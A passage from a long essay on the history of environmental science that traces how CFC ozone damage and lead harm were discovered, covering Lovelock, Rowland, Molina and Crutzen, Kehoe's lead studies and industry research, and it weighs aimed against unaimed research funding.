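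Lovelock (1971), in *Atmospheric Fluorine Compounds as Indicators of Air Movements*, a letter to *Nature*, proposed using these gases to trace air movements. He wrote that gaseous fluorine compounds are not thought to occur naturally in the air, and that living things probably contribute little. Christie (2001), in *Molina and Rowland*, explains that air from industrial regions contains a lot of CFCs and air from the Arctic or the open ocean contains little, so a scientist can use the level to tell where the air has been. She reports increases of up to twentyfold when the wind blew from the continent. Lovelock gives a threefold increase in all his later accounts, perhaps because he was describing a typical haze and she was giving the most extreme readings.

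*A preliminary evaluation of gas air tracers* (1963) had already suggested deliberately releasing CFC-12 or another fluorine compound and collecting bottles of air to see where it went. Lovelock realised that industry was already releasing such a tracer across whole continents. A tracer is useful only if it lasts long enough to be detected far from its source, so he valued CFCs for their stability, which also allowed them to accumulate.

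### A refused grant and a free berth

Lovelock could find out whether the gas was everywhere by measuring it on a ship sailing to the southern hemisphere. Peter Fellgett, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, suggested that he apply to the Natural Environment Research Council, a British public funder of such research. The Council's reviewers turned him down. As Lovelock remembered it, one senior chemist called the proposal bogus and wrote that every schoolboy knew CFCs were among the most inert compounds in existence, so they would be hard to measure even in parts per million, yet Lovelock claimed he could measure them in parts per trillion.

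The Council's own staff were unhappy with the decision but could not overrule the reviewers. A Mrs Howells came to his house to check that the apparatus worked, then offered him a place on the research ship *Shackleton*, which was sailing anyway, and said the Council would pay his fare home from Montevideo.

In his 1997 lecture he said that he and his wife had paid for the research out of their housekeeping money, at a total cost of about 40,000 yen, then roughly £200. In 2001 he said "a few hundred pounds". These figures agree, but they cover only his own costs. The Council provided the ship and the ticket home, so public money covered most of the voyage's full cost.

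The story of the refusal depends on Lovelock's memory. The chemist Andrea Sella tells it too, but he thanks Lovelock for his reminiscences, so his version is not independent. Lovelock could misremember in his own favor. He said in 2001 that his detector had supplied the data for Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book about pesticides, but Ettre and Morris point out that the book cites work from the 1950s that used other techniques. Still, the story of the grant is probably true in outline, because it is detailed, he told it consistently, and part of it flatters the Council's staff.

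If so, the rejection is weak evidence about whether funders neglected unaimed research. The reviewers thought the measurement was impossible, and a funder devoted entirely to basic science might have rejected the proposal for the same reason. The reviewers did not complain that the question was useless or that the money should go to safety testing.

### The voyage of the *Shackleton*

The ship left for Antarctica in November 1971 carrying a homemade chromatograph. Lovelock took a few measurements a day and, he told Sella, spent most of his remaining time on deck in the sun. The apparatus ran for the whole six months. The ticket from Montevideo suggests that he went home partway through, in which case somebody else must have kept it running.

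Lovelock's notebook from the voyage survives, and the Science Museum Group's *James Lovelock’s notebook from the RRS Shackleton voyage* describes it as the original data for "Halogenated Hydrocarbons in and over the Atlantic", which he published with R. J. Maggs and R. J. Wade in *Nature* in January 1973. CFCs were present all the way from Britain to the Antarctic. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* gives the range for CFC-11 and CFC-12 as a few to 230 parts per trillion.

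According to Sella, the levels dropped markedly in the southern hemisphere. This would be expected of a gas that comes mostly from the industrial north. Lovelock estimated that a gas takes about two years to mix through the whole atmosphere, so the south would always lag behind while emissions were rising. But the gas had reached the south, so it lasted long enough to get there, and the 50 parts per trillion in the Atlantic wind in Ireland could not have been just a plume from America.

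### More than a million tonnes

Fifty parts per trillion sounds like almost nothing, but the atmosphere is very large. It contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of gas, a mole being the chemist's standard number of molecules, and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137 grams. The total is therefore:

- 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air × 50 × 10⁻¹² = 9 × 10⁹ moles of CFC-11
- 9 × 10⁹ moles × 137 grams = 1.2 × 10¹² grams, or about 1.2 million tonnes

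This is probably a little high, since it applies the level in clean northern air to the south as well.

By the early 1970s the world was making nearly a million tons of CFCs a year, and CFC-11 was only part of that. Sunlight, chemical reactions and rain quickly remove most pollutants from the lower atmosphere. If CFC-11 had lasted only five weeks, the air could have held no more than five weeks' output, or less than 100,000 tons, but it actually held more than ten times that amount.

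Lovelock made a more direct comparison when he met Ray McCarthy, who ran the CFC laboratory at Du Pont, the largest producer. The Lawrence Hall of Science dates their meeting to 1971. Lovelock had estimated how many tons of CFCs were in the world's air, and he asked McCarthy how many tons had evaporated since manufacture began. The two figures were about the same, which surprised both men. Almost none of the gas ever released seemed to have been destroyed.

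If the date is right, Lovelock made his estimate before the voyage or in its first weeks, from air sampled in only a few places. The measurements from the rest of the voyage made it much safer to assume those places were typical of the world.

The match was also less precise than it sounds. Lovelock later said he had been fairly sure that his calibration method was accurate to within 20 per cent. The Lawrence Hall of Science gives CFC-11 a lifetime of 45 years, so the atmosphere loses about 2 per cent of it each year. Production had grown so fast that most of the gas in the air in 1971 was only a few years old, and only about a tenth of all that had ever been released would have gone. An estimate with a 20 per cent margin could not show whether the gas was being destroyed very slowly or not at all. The slow loss turned out to be dangerous because it was happening in the ozone layer.

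### "No conceivable hazard"

The 1973 paper said that the presence of these compounds "constitutes no conceivable hazard". If Lovelock meant a hazard to people breathing the air, he was right. He put the mid-1970s level of CFC-12 in open air at 80 parts per trillion, about one twelve-millionth of the workplace limit of 1,000 parts per million. It was natural to think that an almost inert gas, at a concentration almost nobody could measure, could not hurt anyone.

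The mistake was to assume that CFCs would be as inert everywhere as they are near the ground. Lovelock came close to seeing the problem. He said in 1997 that before the voyage he had wondered whether CFCs were accumulating "without any means for their removal". When the measurements suggested that they were, he seems to have taken this as the answer. He did not ask where a gas ends up if nothing in the lower atmosphere removes it, whether the stronger ultraviolet light higher up could break it apart, or what the pieces would do. Rowland, who first heard of the measurements early in 1972, investigated what finally happened to the gas.

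Lovelock later called the sentence a "gratuitous blunder", according to SourceWatch's *James Lovelock*, a page that is hostile to him but gives page numbers from his autobiography. The paper did not need the sentence, because he had measured how much CFC was in the air, and his measurements had no bearing on whether it was safe.

### Was he looking for harm?

Lovelock is a weaker example than Patterson of a scientist who wasn't looking for harm. Patterson was studying the age of rocks, whereas Lovelock began by asking whether a haze was pollution. That is a question about the environment and arguably about harm, since he already suspected smog. He also said he shared Rachel Carson's concern about damage to the natural world, so it would be incomplete to describe him as a pure scientist who stumbled on a pollutant.

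But Lovelock was using CFCs to label the air, as a plumber might put dye in a drain to find out where it leads, and this could not tell him whether they were harmful. On the voyage he was also looking for the natural compounds that carry sulphur and iodine from the sea back to the land. He found dimethyl sulphide, a gas, and in 2001 he considered this in many ways a far more important discovery than the CFCs. So his CFC measurements were not aimed at the harm that mattered, even though he made the first of them while investigating a different kind of pollution.

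Lovelock had the best instrument in the world for measuring CFCs, knew that they were spreading across the globe, and cared about the environment, but he still concluded that they were safe. His skill with instruments let him detect the gas, but recognising the harm required knowledge of stratospheric chemistry, which he had not applied.

Lovelock was slow to change his mind even after Rowland and Mario Molina warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. That year he took samples from a Royal Air Force plane and found that the level of CFCs dropped at high altitude, as they had predicted. He accepted that the stratosphere was destroying the gas but doubted there was enough of it to do serious damage. According to SourceWatch, he wrote in his autobiography that he had been the main witness for the industry's defence at a congressional hearing in 1974. In 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's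 *Spray cans and the perils of environmental dissent* reported that he and the writer Michael Allaby still thought it was too early to ban CFCs in spray cans. They argued that the evidence was too uncertain, without claiming that there was no danger.

By 1997 he had decided that this was wrong too. He had thought governments should monitor the gases instead of banning them, and he had underestimated how long countries would take to agree on a ban once they needed one.

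## Where the ozone chemistry came from

In 1973 and 1974, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina worked out why the CFCs that Lovelock had measured were dangerous. In the popular account, their discovery grew out of pure curiosity. The DOE Office of Science, which funds basic research for the American government, gives a version of this account in which Rowland was studying atoms produced by nuclear reactions and extended this work to the chlorine atoms that sunlight frees from CFCs. The Office's predecessors paid for the research, so it has a reason to favor this version. The 1995 Nobel Prize *Award ceremony speech* gave a different impression, describing "an unusually close connection with the consequences of modern technology".

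Besides Lovelock's measurements, Rowland and Molina needed to know how sunlight makes and destroys ozone, how fast chlorine reacts with it, and how a trace of one gas can control a much larger amount of another. Different people had worked on these questions for different reasons, and some were worried about pollution.

### How ozone forms and disappears

An ozone molecule, O3, has three oxygen atoms, whereas ordinary oxygen, O2, has two. In 1930 Sydney Chapman explained the ozone layer with four reactions:

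1. O2 + ultraviolet light → O + O
2. O + O2 + M → O3 + M
3. O3 + ultraviolet light → O2 + O
4. O + O3 → 2 O2

The first reaction needs ultraviolet light with a wavelength below 242 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which has enough energy to split an oxygen molecule. In the second, a free oxygen atom joins another oxygen molecule to make ozone. M is any nearby molecule that carries away the spare energy.

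In the third reaction, ozone absorbs ultraviolet light and splits, which protects life on the ground. The loss of ozone is usually brief, because the freed oxygen atom joins another oxygen molecule to form ozone again. Only the fourth reaction turns ozone back into ordinary oxygen for good.

The amount of ozone levels off when the first reaction makes it as fast as the fourth removes it. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, put this amount at about 3 in every 10 million molecules of air. About 90 per cent of the ozone is between 10 and 50 kilometres up. At ground-level pressure, all the ozone in the stratosphere would form a layer 3 millimetres thick.

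By the 1960s, scientists could measure the ozone layer well enough to see that it contained only about half as much ozone as Chapman's theory predicted. They were confident about how ozone formed, so they suspected that a process missing from his theory was also removing it.

The missing process turned out to involve catalysts, substances that speed up a reaction without being used up. One of them is nitric oxide, NO:

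- NO + O3 → NO2 + O2
- NO2 + O → NO + O2

Chlorine atoms do the same thing:

- Cl + O3 → ClO + O2
- ClO + O → Cl + O2

Either pair of reactions adds up to O + O3 → 2 O2, which is Chapman's fourth reaction. The catalyst makes this happen much faster, and the second step regenerates it, so nitrogen oxides at a few parts per billion can control ozone at several parts per million.

### What happens to a CFC molecule

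Molina joined Rowland's laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, in autumn 1973. Rowland offered him several projects, and he chose the one furthest from either man's previous work, which was to find out what eventually happens to CFCs in the air.

Rowland and Molina began with the three ways most gases leave the lower atmosphere. Bonolis writes in *Prof. Dr. Mario José Molina > Research Profile* that Molina searched systematically for a process that would destroy CFCs there and found none.

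| Way out | A gas that leaves this way | Why CFCs don't |
|---|---|---|
| Visible sunlight breaks it apart | Chlorine (Cl2), which is green | They are colourless, so visible light passes through them |
| Rain dissolves it | Hydrogen chloride (HCl) | They hardly dissolve in water |
| Oxidising agents in the air react with it | Methyl chloride (CH3Cl) | They have no carbon–hydrogen bonds, and the oxidising agents leave them alone |

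This left ultraviolet light. Chemists already knew from the laboratory that CFC-11 absorbs light with wavelengths below 220 nanometres, which breaks off a chlorine atom:

CCl3F + ultraviolet light → CCl2F + Cl

Oxygen and ozone higher up block this light from reaching CFC molecules near the ground. A molecule has to drift up to about 25 or 30 kilometres before it is above enough of the ozone for the light to reach it. More than 98 per cent of the atmosphere is below 30 kilometres, so very few CFC molecules are that high at any one time.

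This explains how CFCs can last for decades even though they would survive at most a few weeks at the top of the atmosphere. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one molecule in a hundred is high enough for the light to reach it, and that molecules there last six months on average. Sunlight then destroys 2 per cent of the total each year, and the average molecule lasts 50 years.

For the real calculation, Rowland and Molina had to estimate how quickly air mixes upwards. They tried several values and got similar results, because CFC-11 breaks up so much faster with each kilometre of altitude between 20 and 30 km that little of it gets higher, however fast the air mixes. They estimated that CFC-11 would last 40 to 55 years on average and CFC-12 75 to 150 years. Other mixing values raised the estimate for CFC-11 to as much as 75 years.

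These estimates were based on the assumption that nothing was removing CFCs in the lower atmosphere. Two later findings supported the estimates. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air from the stratosphere and found that the amount of CFC-11 fell with height as Rowland and Molina had calculated. By 1995 scientists could also compare the amount of each gas released with the amount still in the air, which gave lifetimes of 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12.

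### One chlorine atom, 100,000 ozone molecules

Rowland and Molina had now answered their original question, but they went on to ask what the freed chlorine atoms would do at an altitude of 30 kilometres.

They found that a chlorine atom at that height is about a thousand times more likely to react with ozone than with methane, the main alternative. The reaction with ozone produces chlorine monoxide (ClO). In daylight, ClO reacts with an oxygen atom within a minute or two and releases the chlorine, which can then destroy another ozone molecule.

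The cycle pauses when chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, or when ClO combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Neither compound destroys ozone, but other reactions can free the chlorine from both. The chlorine stops destroying ozone for good only when it sinks into the lower atmosphere as hydrogen chloride and rain washes it out.

Rowland estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. If it destroys about a thousand before it reacts with methane, it would have to return to the cycle about a hundred times to reach that total. At one or two minutes per ozone molecule, this would take roughly 70 to 140 days of continuous sunlight. Gases usually stay in the stratosphere longer than that, so the total is plausible.

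A molecule of CFC-11 contains three chlorine atoms, so a gram could eventually destroy about 100 kilograms of ozone. Over the following century or so, one year's release of about a million tons could destroy thirty or forty times as much ozone as the atmosphere contains.

Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer would get thinner but not disappear. Rowland and Molina predicted that if CFC production stayed at its 1974 rate, the layer would eventually lose 7 to 13 per cent of its ozone, according to the American Institute of Physics article *Nobel Chemistry Prize Gives a Stratospheric Boost to Atmospheric Scientists*.

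They reached this point within about three months. When Rowland's wife asked how the work was going, he said it was going very well, but it looked like the end of the world. They sent a short paper to *Nature* in late January 1974, which published it in June.

### Crutzen and the missing ozone

Paul Crutzen, a Dutch engineer who had trained to build bridges, worked out the nitrogen cycle in ozone chemistry. In 1959 he took a job as a computer programmer at Stockholm University's meteorology institute, although he had never programmed. Around 1965 the institute asked him to help an American scientist build a computer model of ozone, and he started reading about the chemistry.

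Crutzen described this period in an interview with Gräslund (*Paul J. Crutzen*, 2000). He said he had noticed scientists repeating each other's claims as if they were obvious, when they weren't obvious to him. The institute gave him more and more time to pursue his own questions instead of programming for other people, which he said was maybe "not totally legal."

The leading explanation for the missing ozone at the time was that hydroxyl, a fragment of a water molecule, was destroying it. Crutzen's 1968 thesis showed that the reaction speeds in this theory had to be wrong, because they could not explain how much ozone there was at different heights above 25 kilometres and implied that ozone near the ground would vanish within days. He suggested studying nitrogen compounds.

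Nobody had measured nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere. In 1969 Crutzen went to Oxford on a fellowship from the European Space Research Organisation, and the head of his group gave him a record of sunlight taken from a balloon. It showed signs of nitric acid, which let him estimate the amount of nitrogen oxides. In 1970 he published a paper showing that these oxides could account for the missing ozone.

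Crutzen also worked out how nitrogen oxides reach the stratosphere. Microbes in soil and water produce nitrous oxide (laughing gas), which is unreactive enough to survive until it drifts into the stratosphere, where part of it turns into nitric oxide. According to AIP, the atmospheric scientist Ralph Cicerone said that nobody before Crutzen had realised that a reactive chemical could get into the stratosphere by travelling in an inert form. CFCs carry chlorine upwards in the same way.

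Up to this point, Crutzen had been studying natural processes, not pollution. Bonolis, in *Prof. Dr. Paul J. Crutzen > Research Profile*, quotes him as saying that he had begun "with the ambition to do basic research related to natural processes". He told Gräslund the same thing, and the dates support him. He first saw figures for pollution from supersonic aircraft in the autumn of 1970, after he had published his paper on natural nitrogen oxides.

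### Supersonic aircraft

Around 1970, American, European and Soviet manufacturers were planning fleets of supersonic airliners that would fly in the stratosphere. The figures Crutzen saw were estimates of how much nitrogen oxide these aircraft would release about 20 kilometres up, close to the ozone layer. They came from a study sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose participants had met in July 1970 to consider environmental problems.

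Crutzen compared this with the amount that forms naturally and saw at once that the aircraft could be a serious threat. The people at the MIT meeting had taken no notice of his paper. They were doing aimed research and looking at the right pollutant, but they lacked the chemistry that someone else had worked out while studying natural ozone.

Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, reached the same conclusion independently. Americans arguing about supersonic aircraft and ozone had worried mostly about the water vapour in the exhaust, which produces hydroxyl. Johnston, an expert on how nitrogen oxides react, realised that they were the bigger danger. In the summer of 1971 he warned in *Science* that the aircraft could cut ozone by about half.

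His warning came from aimed research, although it depended on knowledge of reactions that he already had. He told AIP that Congress had ruled against the American aircraft by the time he finished the study, so it came too late to affect that decision. But European and Soviet manufacturers were still building theirs, and governments started large research programmes, in good part because of his warning. The main American one was the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, under the Department of Transportation.

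Scientists knew so little about the stratosphere that some called it the "ignorosphere". Crutzen remembered that only a handful of people had been studying the ozone layer before the aircraft scare, and that a great deal of money came in afterwards. The research programmes confirmed that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in the stratosphere. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences recommended warning regulators about large fleets of high-flying aircraft.

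The fleets were never built, mainly because they would have cost too much. The research was about a harm that hardly happened, but it produced people who understood how small amounts of a pollutant could damage the ozone layer. Crutzen told Gräslund that the research had laid the basis for a more serious concern about the gas in spray cans.

### Chlorine without a source

Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, two American scientists, found the chlorine cycle before Rowland and Molina did, and presented it at a conference in Kyoto in the autumn of 1973. They were thinking about hydrogen chloride from volcanoes and about the space shuttle, whose solid-fuel rockets would release chlorine as it climbed.

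Bonolis writes that researchers had turned to chlorine during work that the aircraft programme encouraged, so the first discovery of the chlorine cycle was at least partly deliberate. Volcanoes are a natural source of chlorine, and Rowland said only that the two men were "interested in" both possibilities, while Molina remembered them as worried about both.

They calculated that chlorine at one part per billion would destroy a significant amount of ozone, but they couldn't find a source that would supply that much. Other research had shown that volcanoes put very little chlorine into the stratosphere, and the shuttle had not flown yet. Lovelock had measured a source of chlorine, but he didn't know what the chlorine would do.

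Lovelock found 50 parts per trillion of CFC-11 in clean air. If all of it broke up, it would release 150 parts per trillion of chlorine, about a seventh of the level that Stolarski and Cicerone had considered. In 1987 northern air contained 250 parts per trillion of CFC-11, enough to produce three-quarters of that level without counting CFC-12 or any other gas.

Rowland (1987) wrote that he and Molina found the cycle independently, before Stolarski and Cicerone's work was in print. They learned of that work from Johnston, whom they visited in Berkeley to check their results with someone who knew the stratosphere.

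Rowland and Molina's work on chlorine did depend on research into the nitrogen cycle. In their joint lecture in 2000, Molina said that Crutzen and Johnston had taught them how tiny amounts of a catalyst could control ozone. They grasped how serious the chlorine problem was when they compared the amount of chlorine that industry was releasing with the amount of nitrogen oxides that controlled ozone naturally. They owed this comparison to Crutzen, who had been studying nature, and Johnston, who had been worried about aircraft.

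### Hot atoms and reaction speeds

Rowland's earlier research had nothing to do with pollution. In the summers of 1953 to 1955 he put a mixture of glucose and a lithium compound into a nuclear reactor at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The reactor turned some of the lithium into tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The tritium atoms flew off so fast that they broke chemical bonds and lodged in the glucose. Chemists call atoms moving this fast "hot atoms", and they can take part in reactions that ordinary atoms cannot.

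The Atomic Energy Commission liked this work and paid for it from 1956. Rowland's group later did similar experiments with radioactive chlorine and fluorine, two of the three elements in CFCs. Molina said CFCs resembled chemicals the group was already studying for purely scientific reasons.

The contribution of hot-atom research to the discovery is harder to judge. It gave Rowland useful long experience with chlorine and steady funding. But to predict what chlorine would do in the stratosphere, he and Molina needed to know how fast ordinary chlorine atoms react with ozone, methane and other gases. Rowland said in his Nobel lecture that chemists had already measured these rates in the laboratory.

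He didn't say who had measured them or why. Chemists had been measuring the speeds of gas reactions for decades without thinking about the ozone layer, so this was probably mostly unaimed research. Some of the later measurements may have been aimed, since the aircraft scare had made the chemistry of the stratosphere urgent by 1973.

### A train to Vienna

In 1970 Rowland stepped down as head of his department and began looking for something new to study. People were talking about the environment, including his own family, so he went to a meeting in Salzburg on environmental uses of radioactivity. *Prof. Dr. F. Sherwood Rowland > Research Profile*, by Bonolis, recounts that on the train to Vienna afterwards he shared a compartment with an official from the Atomic Energy Commission who was organising workshops to bring chemists and meteorologists together. The official learned that Rowland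 was interested in the atmosphere.

Rowland attended the second workshop, in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 1972, where Lester Machta reported that Lovelock had found CFC-11 in both hemispheres. Lovelock didn't publish his results from the *Shackleton* until a year later, so the workshop gave Rowland an early start. But Rowland didn't propose studying the gas until 1973, in his regular yearly funding request to the Commission. He probably didn't yet suspect a danger to the whole planet, or he would have moved faster.

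The Commission agreed, on condition that Rowland pay for the new study out of money already set aside for his work on radioactivity. He had worked for the Commission for seventeen years by then and just told it what he wanted to find out, whereas Harrison Brown had needed to promise it uranium before it would pay for Clair Patterson to date the Earth.

The Commission was just as relaxed about the results, asking only for a yearly summary. The paper in *Nature* was short, and Rowland expected a journal to take a long time to publish a full account, so in the summer of 1974 he and Molina wrote a 150-page report and sent it to the Commission. They took five copies to a meeting of the American Chemical Society that September, and within a few weeks people had asked for about 250 more.

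This is better evidence for flexible grants than for funding basic science. The Commission let Rowland, a chemist it trusted, follow up something he had heard at a workshop, in a field where he had no experience. It could have given the same freedom to someone testing CFCs for safety. A funder of basic science that held all its grant holders to their original plans would have kept Rowland working on radioactivity.

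### Why Rowland and Molina asked

Rowland said he saw a new compound in the atmosphere and wanted to know what would happen to it. In 2000 he said there was "no thought at the start" that people might need to worry. By his account, the work "took an ominous turn" only when he and Molina discovered the chain reaction.

Molina's motives were more mixed. He told the Academy of Achievement that the project had begun "just with curiosity", but also that he had wondered whether releasing the gases could do any damage. He thought it probably couldn't, but that somebody ought to check. In the lecture with Rowland, he said it was "very bad manners" to release chemicals without knowing what would happen to them. As a student at Berkeley, he had used lasers and been dismayed to learn that others were developing similar ones as weapons, and he wanted to do research that was useful to society.

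Both men were speaking long after the event, when they knew how it had turned out. But the question they put to the Commission was where the gas went, not what it harmed, so their work was not aimed at finding harm until they understood the chain reaction in the winter of 1973–74.

It may have helped Rowland and Molina that they asked what finally happens to CFCs in the air, not whether the gases were dangerous. Molina said they learned later that other scientists had also wondered about CFCs and had decided there was nothing to worry about, because the gases were stable, safe to breathe and present only in parts per trillion. Someone asking about danger could stop there, but Rowland and Molina couldn't answer their question without following the gases into the ozone layer.

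### How much of the popular account survives

Stolarski and Cicerone found the chlorine cycle first, while thinking partly about rocket exhaust. The popular account is wrong about this, though it is right about Crutzen's nitrogen cycle and nearly right about the question Rowland and Molina began with.

It also leaves out the aircraft scare. Rowland and Molina could probably have found the chlorine cycle without the scare, since they worked out the reactions by themselves. But the scare had led many scientists to study the ozone layer, previously a subject for a handful of specialists, so the two newcomers could take their result to someone who had already thought hard about a similar threat.

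Crutzen's own work in the same months suggests that aimed research could also have uncovered the danger. By the autumn of 1973 he was looking for man-made chlorine that might reach the stratosphere, starting with DDT and other pesticides. At the beginning of 1974 he read Lovelock's paper, with its estimates of CFC production and its assurance that the gases posed no conceivable hazard. That assurance made him curious about what happened to them.

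He already knew how catalysts destroy ozone and how an inert gas can carry them upwards, so he would probably have found the answer within a year or two. Rowland and Molina sent him their paper before he could get far. If they had never taken up the question, he might have discovered the danger slightly later, and he would have been looking for it. But he would have relied on chemistry he had worked out before he was worried about any danger, and without Lovelock's measurements he might have kept looking at pesticides.

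## What research aimed at harm missed, found and confirmed

Crutzen might have found the danger of CFCs if he had looked for it, so the argument for AI funders depends on showing that research aimed at harm missed the damage. Such research did miss the damage from lead and CFCs at first, even though well-funded scientists were looking in roughly the right places. It was much better at proving the harm once somebody had pointed it out.

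### Kehoe's lead studies

Robert Kehoe, the authority on industrial lead poisoning who called Clair Patterson a zealot, spent more than thirty years studying whether lead endangered the public. General Motors hired him in 1924 to investigate the deaths at the tetraethyl lead plants. Nriagu (1998) writes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that Kehoe became medical director of Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, while also running the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. The lead industry built and equipped the laboratory and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university.

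Kehoe was studying the right danger. In his lectures *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease* (1961), he said that the main health question about leaded petrol had always been how much lead city people absorbed from exhaust. To answer it, he wanted to know how much lead ordinary Americans took in, excreted and retained.

Ten healthy adults took part in the central experiment. For weeks, months or years, staff analysed a duplicate of everything each person ate and drank, collected all their urine and faeces, and took blood once a week. On average, the subjects swallowed 0.21 milligrams of lead a day and passed 0.22 milligrams in their faeces and about 0.03 milligrams in their urine. Kehoe concluded that, in ordinary life, people got rid of lead about as fast as they took it in.

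Some of the subjects also drank measured doses of lead. Kehoe expected the first signs of poisoning when blood reached 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams. He stopped well short of that level and extended the curves on his graphs to estimate when each person would have reached it:

| Subject | Total lead swallowed (milligrams a day) | Estimated time to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| S.W. | 0.6 | Probably never |
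| M.R. | 1.27 | 7.5 to 9 years |
| E.B. | 2.35 | About 4 years |
| I.F. | 3.27 | About 8 months |

Since the lead in S.W.'s blood did not measurably rise in more than a year, Kehoe judged that an adult could safely swallow 0.6 milligrams of lead a day for life, about twice the usual amount. But S.W. was still storing about 8 milligrams a year, enough to double the lead in his body in twelve and a half years if he started with 100 milligrams. Kehoe considered the risk negligible, partly because ordinary people sometimes had that much lead in them already. This only showed that such amounts were common, and he had no independent evidence that they were harmless.

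### Normal or natural

Kehoe knew he needed to compare Americans with people who had little contact with industry. He went to a farming village outside Mexico City, where people had less lead in their blood and urine than Americans generally did, but not clearly less than some Americans. He took this as evidence that lead was a normal part of the human body. Needleman (1998) points out in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* that the villagers cooked in and ate from pottery containing lead. Kehoe had measured the lead in their dishes and dismissed it.

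His chemical analyses also made the natural world look more contaminated than it was. He reported 0.02 milligrams of lead per litre in seawater from the Pacific and the Caribbean, which was the smallest amount his method could detect. He relied partly on that figure when he concluded that tap water in American towns, which contained between 0.003 and 0.04 milligrams per litre, had little if any more lead than natural water.

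He also reported 0.24 milligrams per kilogram in a fresh fish, about 800 times what Patterson and Dorothy Settle later found in fresh tuna. Lead levels in fresh fish probably don't vary that much, so contamination of his sample is the likelier explanation.

Kehoe and Patterson disagreed most sharply about how much lead air naturally contains. Kehoe's averages for four American cities ranged from about 1 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre. He called the natural level a matter for speculation but supposed it was only somewhat lower. According to Nriagu, Patterson put it at 0.0005 micrograms, about a two-thousandth of the lowest city average.

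Kehoe and Patterson nearly agreed, however, about how much lead Americans had in their blood. Kehoe's average was 0.3 parts per million and Patterson's was 0.25. Kehoe considered this comfortably below the level at which people fell ill, but Patterson estimated that it was a hundred times the natural level. Patterson also doubted that there was a safe threshold. He told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that the body responds to a poison by degrees, and that classical lead poisoning is only the extreme end of the range.

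Kehoe did test whether exhaust was adding lead to people's bodies. In 1955 and 1956 his laboratory examined 478 petrol station attendants, mechanics, drivers, traffic policemen and others in three Ohio cities. Their blood contained an average of 0.032 milligrams of lead per 100 grams, almost the same as the comparison group's. Only the mechanics had clearly more, which Kehoe attributed mainly to tasks such as cleaning engines and soldering car bodies. The survey had the same weakness as the Public Health Service's in 1926, because the comparison group was also breathing car exhaust.

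### Why Kehoe missed the damage

Nriagu mainly blames the industry's control of research. At the Surgeon General's conference in 1925, Kehoe promised that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol if anyone showed that it was an actual hazard. Critics therefore had to prove the risk while the public bore it. The Public Health Service then declined to pay for further studies and, on Kehoe's advice, left them to the industry. In 1966 Kehoe told the Senate that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population, with money from the companies that made and distributed the additive.

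Industry funding doesn't fully explain what this research missed, though. The government-funded 1926 study also looked for visible poisoning in adult men and treated the lead in unexposed people as normal. Kehoe also published results that were awkward for his sponsors. He warned about lead poisoning in children, and he calculated that the body absorbs ten to twelve times as much lead from an amount retained in the lungs as from the same amount swallowed. When the *Archives of Environmental Health* asked him to review Patterson's 1965 paper, he recommended publishing it. He wanted readers to see its faults, but he admitted that nobody could hide the issue.

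Better measurements would have shown him that normal lead levels were far from natural, but not what the lead was doing, because he was looking for diagnosable illness, mostly in healthy adults. If lead lowers a child's intelligence test score by a few points, the child does not look ill, and nobody can detect the loss by examining that child alone.

Kehoe's main mistake was defining the harm too narrowly, and contaminated samples helped hide the mistake. The industry's money was probably the main reason it lasted. If there had been many laboratories and several funders, someone might have tested children decades earlier.

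The critics' position was also insecure. Needleman writes that after Patterson refused research money from people at Ethyl Corporation, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Much of this account seems to come from Patterson himself, who told a similar story in his 1995 interview. In 1970 the new Environmental Protection Agency paid the National Research Council to review lead in the air. Kehoe became a consultant to the review, but its organisers left Patterson out.

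### What the CFC manufacturers investigated

CFC manufacturers did less research than the lead industry but asked broader questions. In September 1971 a manager at 3M, an American maker of fluorine compounds, circulated a memo about a Dr Libby's claim that fluorocarbons had "no natural sink", meaning that nothing in nature removes them. Bryce (1971), in *Ecological Aspects of Fluorocarbons*, thought the claim obviously needed attention.

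Richard Ward, a researcher at Du Pont, later described the industry's work to an audience from the cosmetics trade. Ward (1976), in *The Future of Fluorocarbons*, says that between 1970 and 1974 the companies started and paid for a programme to find out how CFCs affected the environment. He lists three results:

- Lovelock's measurements showed that the gases were long-lived and that their levels were rising.
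- Two chemists at the University of California, Riverside, found that CFCs neither contributed to smog nor broke down in it.
- A chemist in Montreal found that energetic ultraviolet light could break them apart.

The programme therefore covered the stratosphere, at least by the end. Ward says the researchers understood that the gases could drift up to where this light was strong enough to free chlorine atoms. In early 1974, they expected the chlorine to turn into chloride and return harmlessly to the oceans.

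They were right about where the chlorine ends up, but they missed the ozone it destroys on the way.

Ward was defending his company's products two years after Rowland and Molina's warning, and may have made the early programme sound more systematic than it was. But his account is not flattering, because in it the manufacturers stopped one step short of the answer.

The industry's researchers lacked the idea that chlorine could act as a catalyst, which Stolarski and Cicerone had presented in 1973. The necessary measurements were available, since Rowland and Molina used published laboratory results. Aiming at a named harm doesn't explain this failure well, because "effects on the environment" was a very broad target. The sponsors' interests may have made a reassuring answer easier to accept, but Lovelock, who was proud of his independence, had accepted one too.

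Delay did a lot of harm because the industry was growing so fast. Manufacturers made 525 million pounds of CFC-11 in 1970 and 815 million in 1974, according to their figures in a document held by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

### Waiting for better evidence

After 1974 the companies spent much more on research. Ward puts the industry's budget at over $1.5 million for 1975 and more than $5 million over three years. Physics Today's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (1975) reported that the companies were defending their products while helping to pay for the studies they had called for. The companies supported a bill that would require a finding of probable harm before the government could restrict CFCs, a softer version of Kehoe's demand in 1925.

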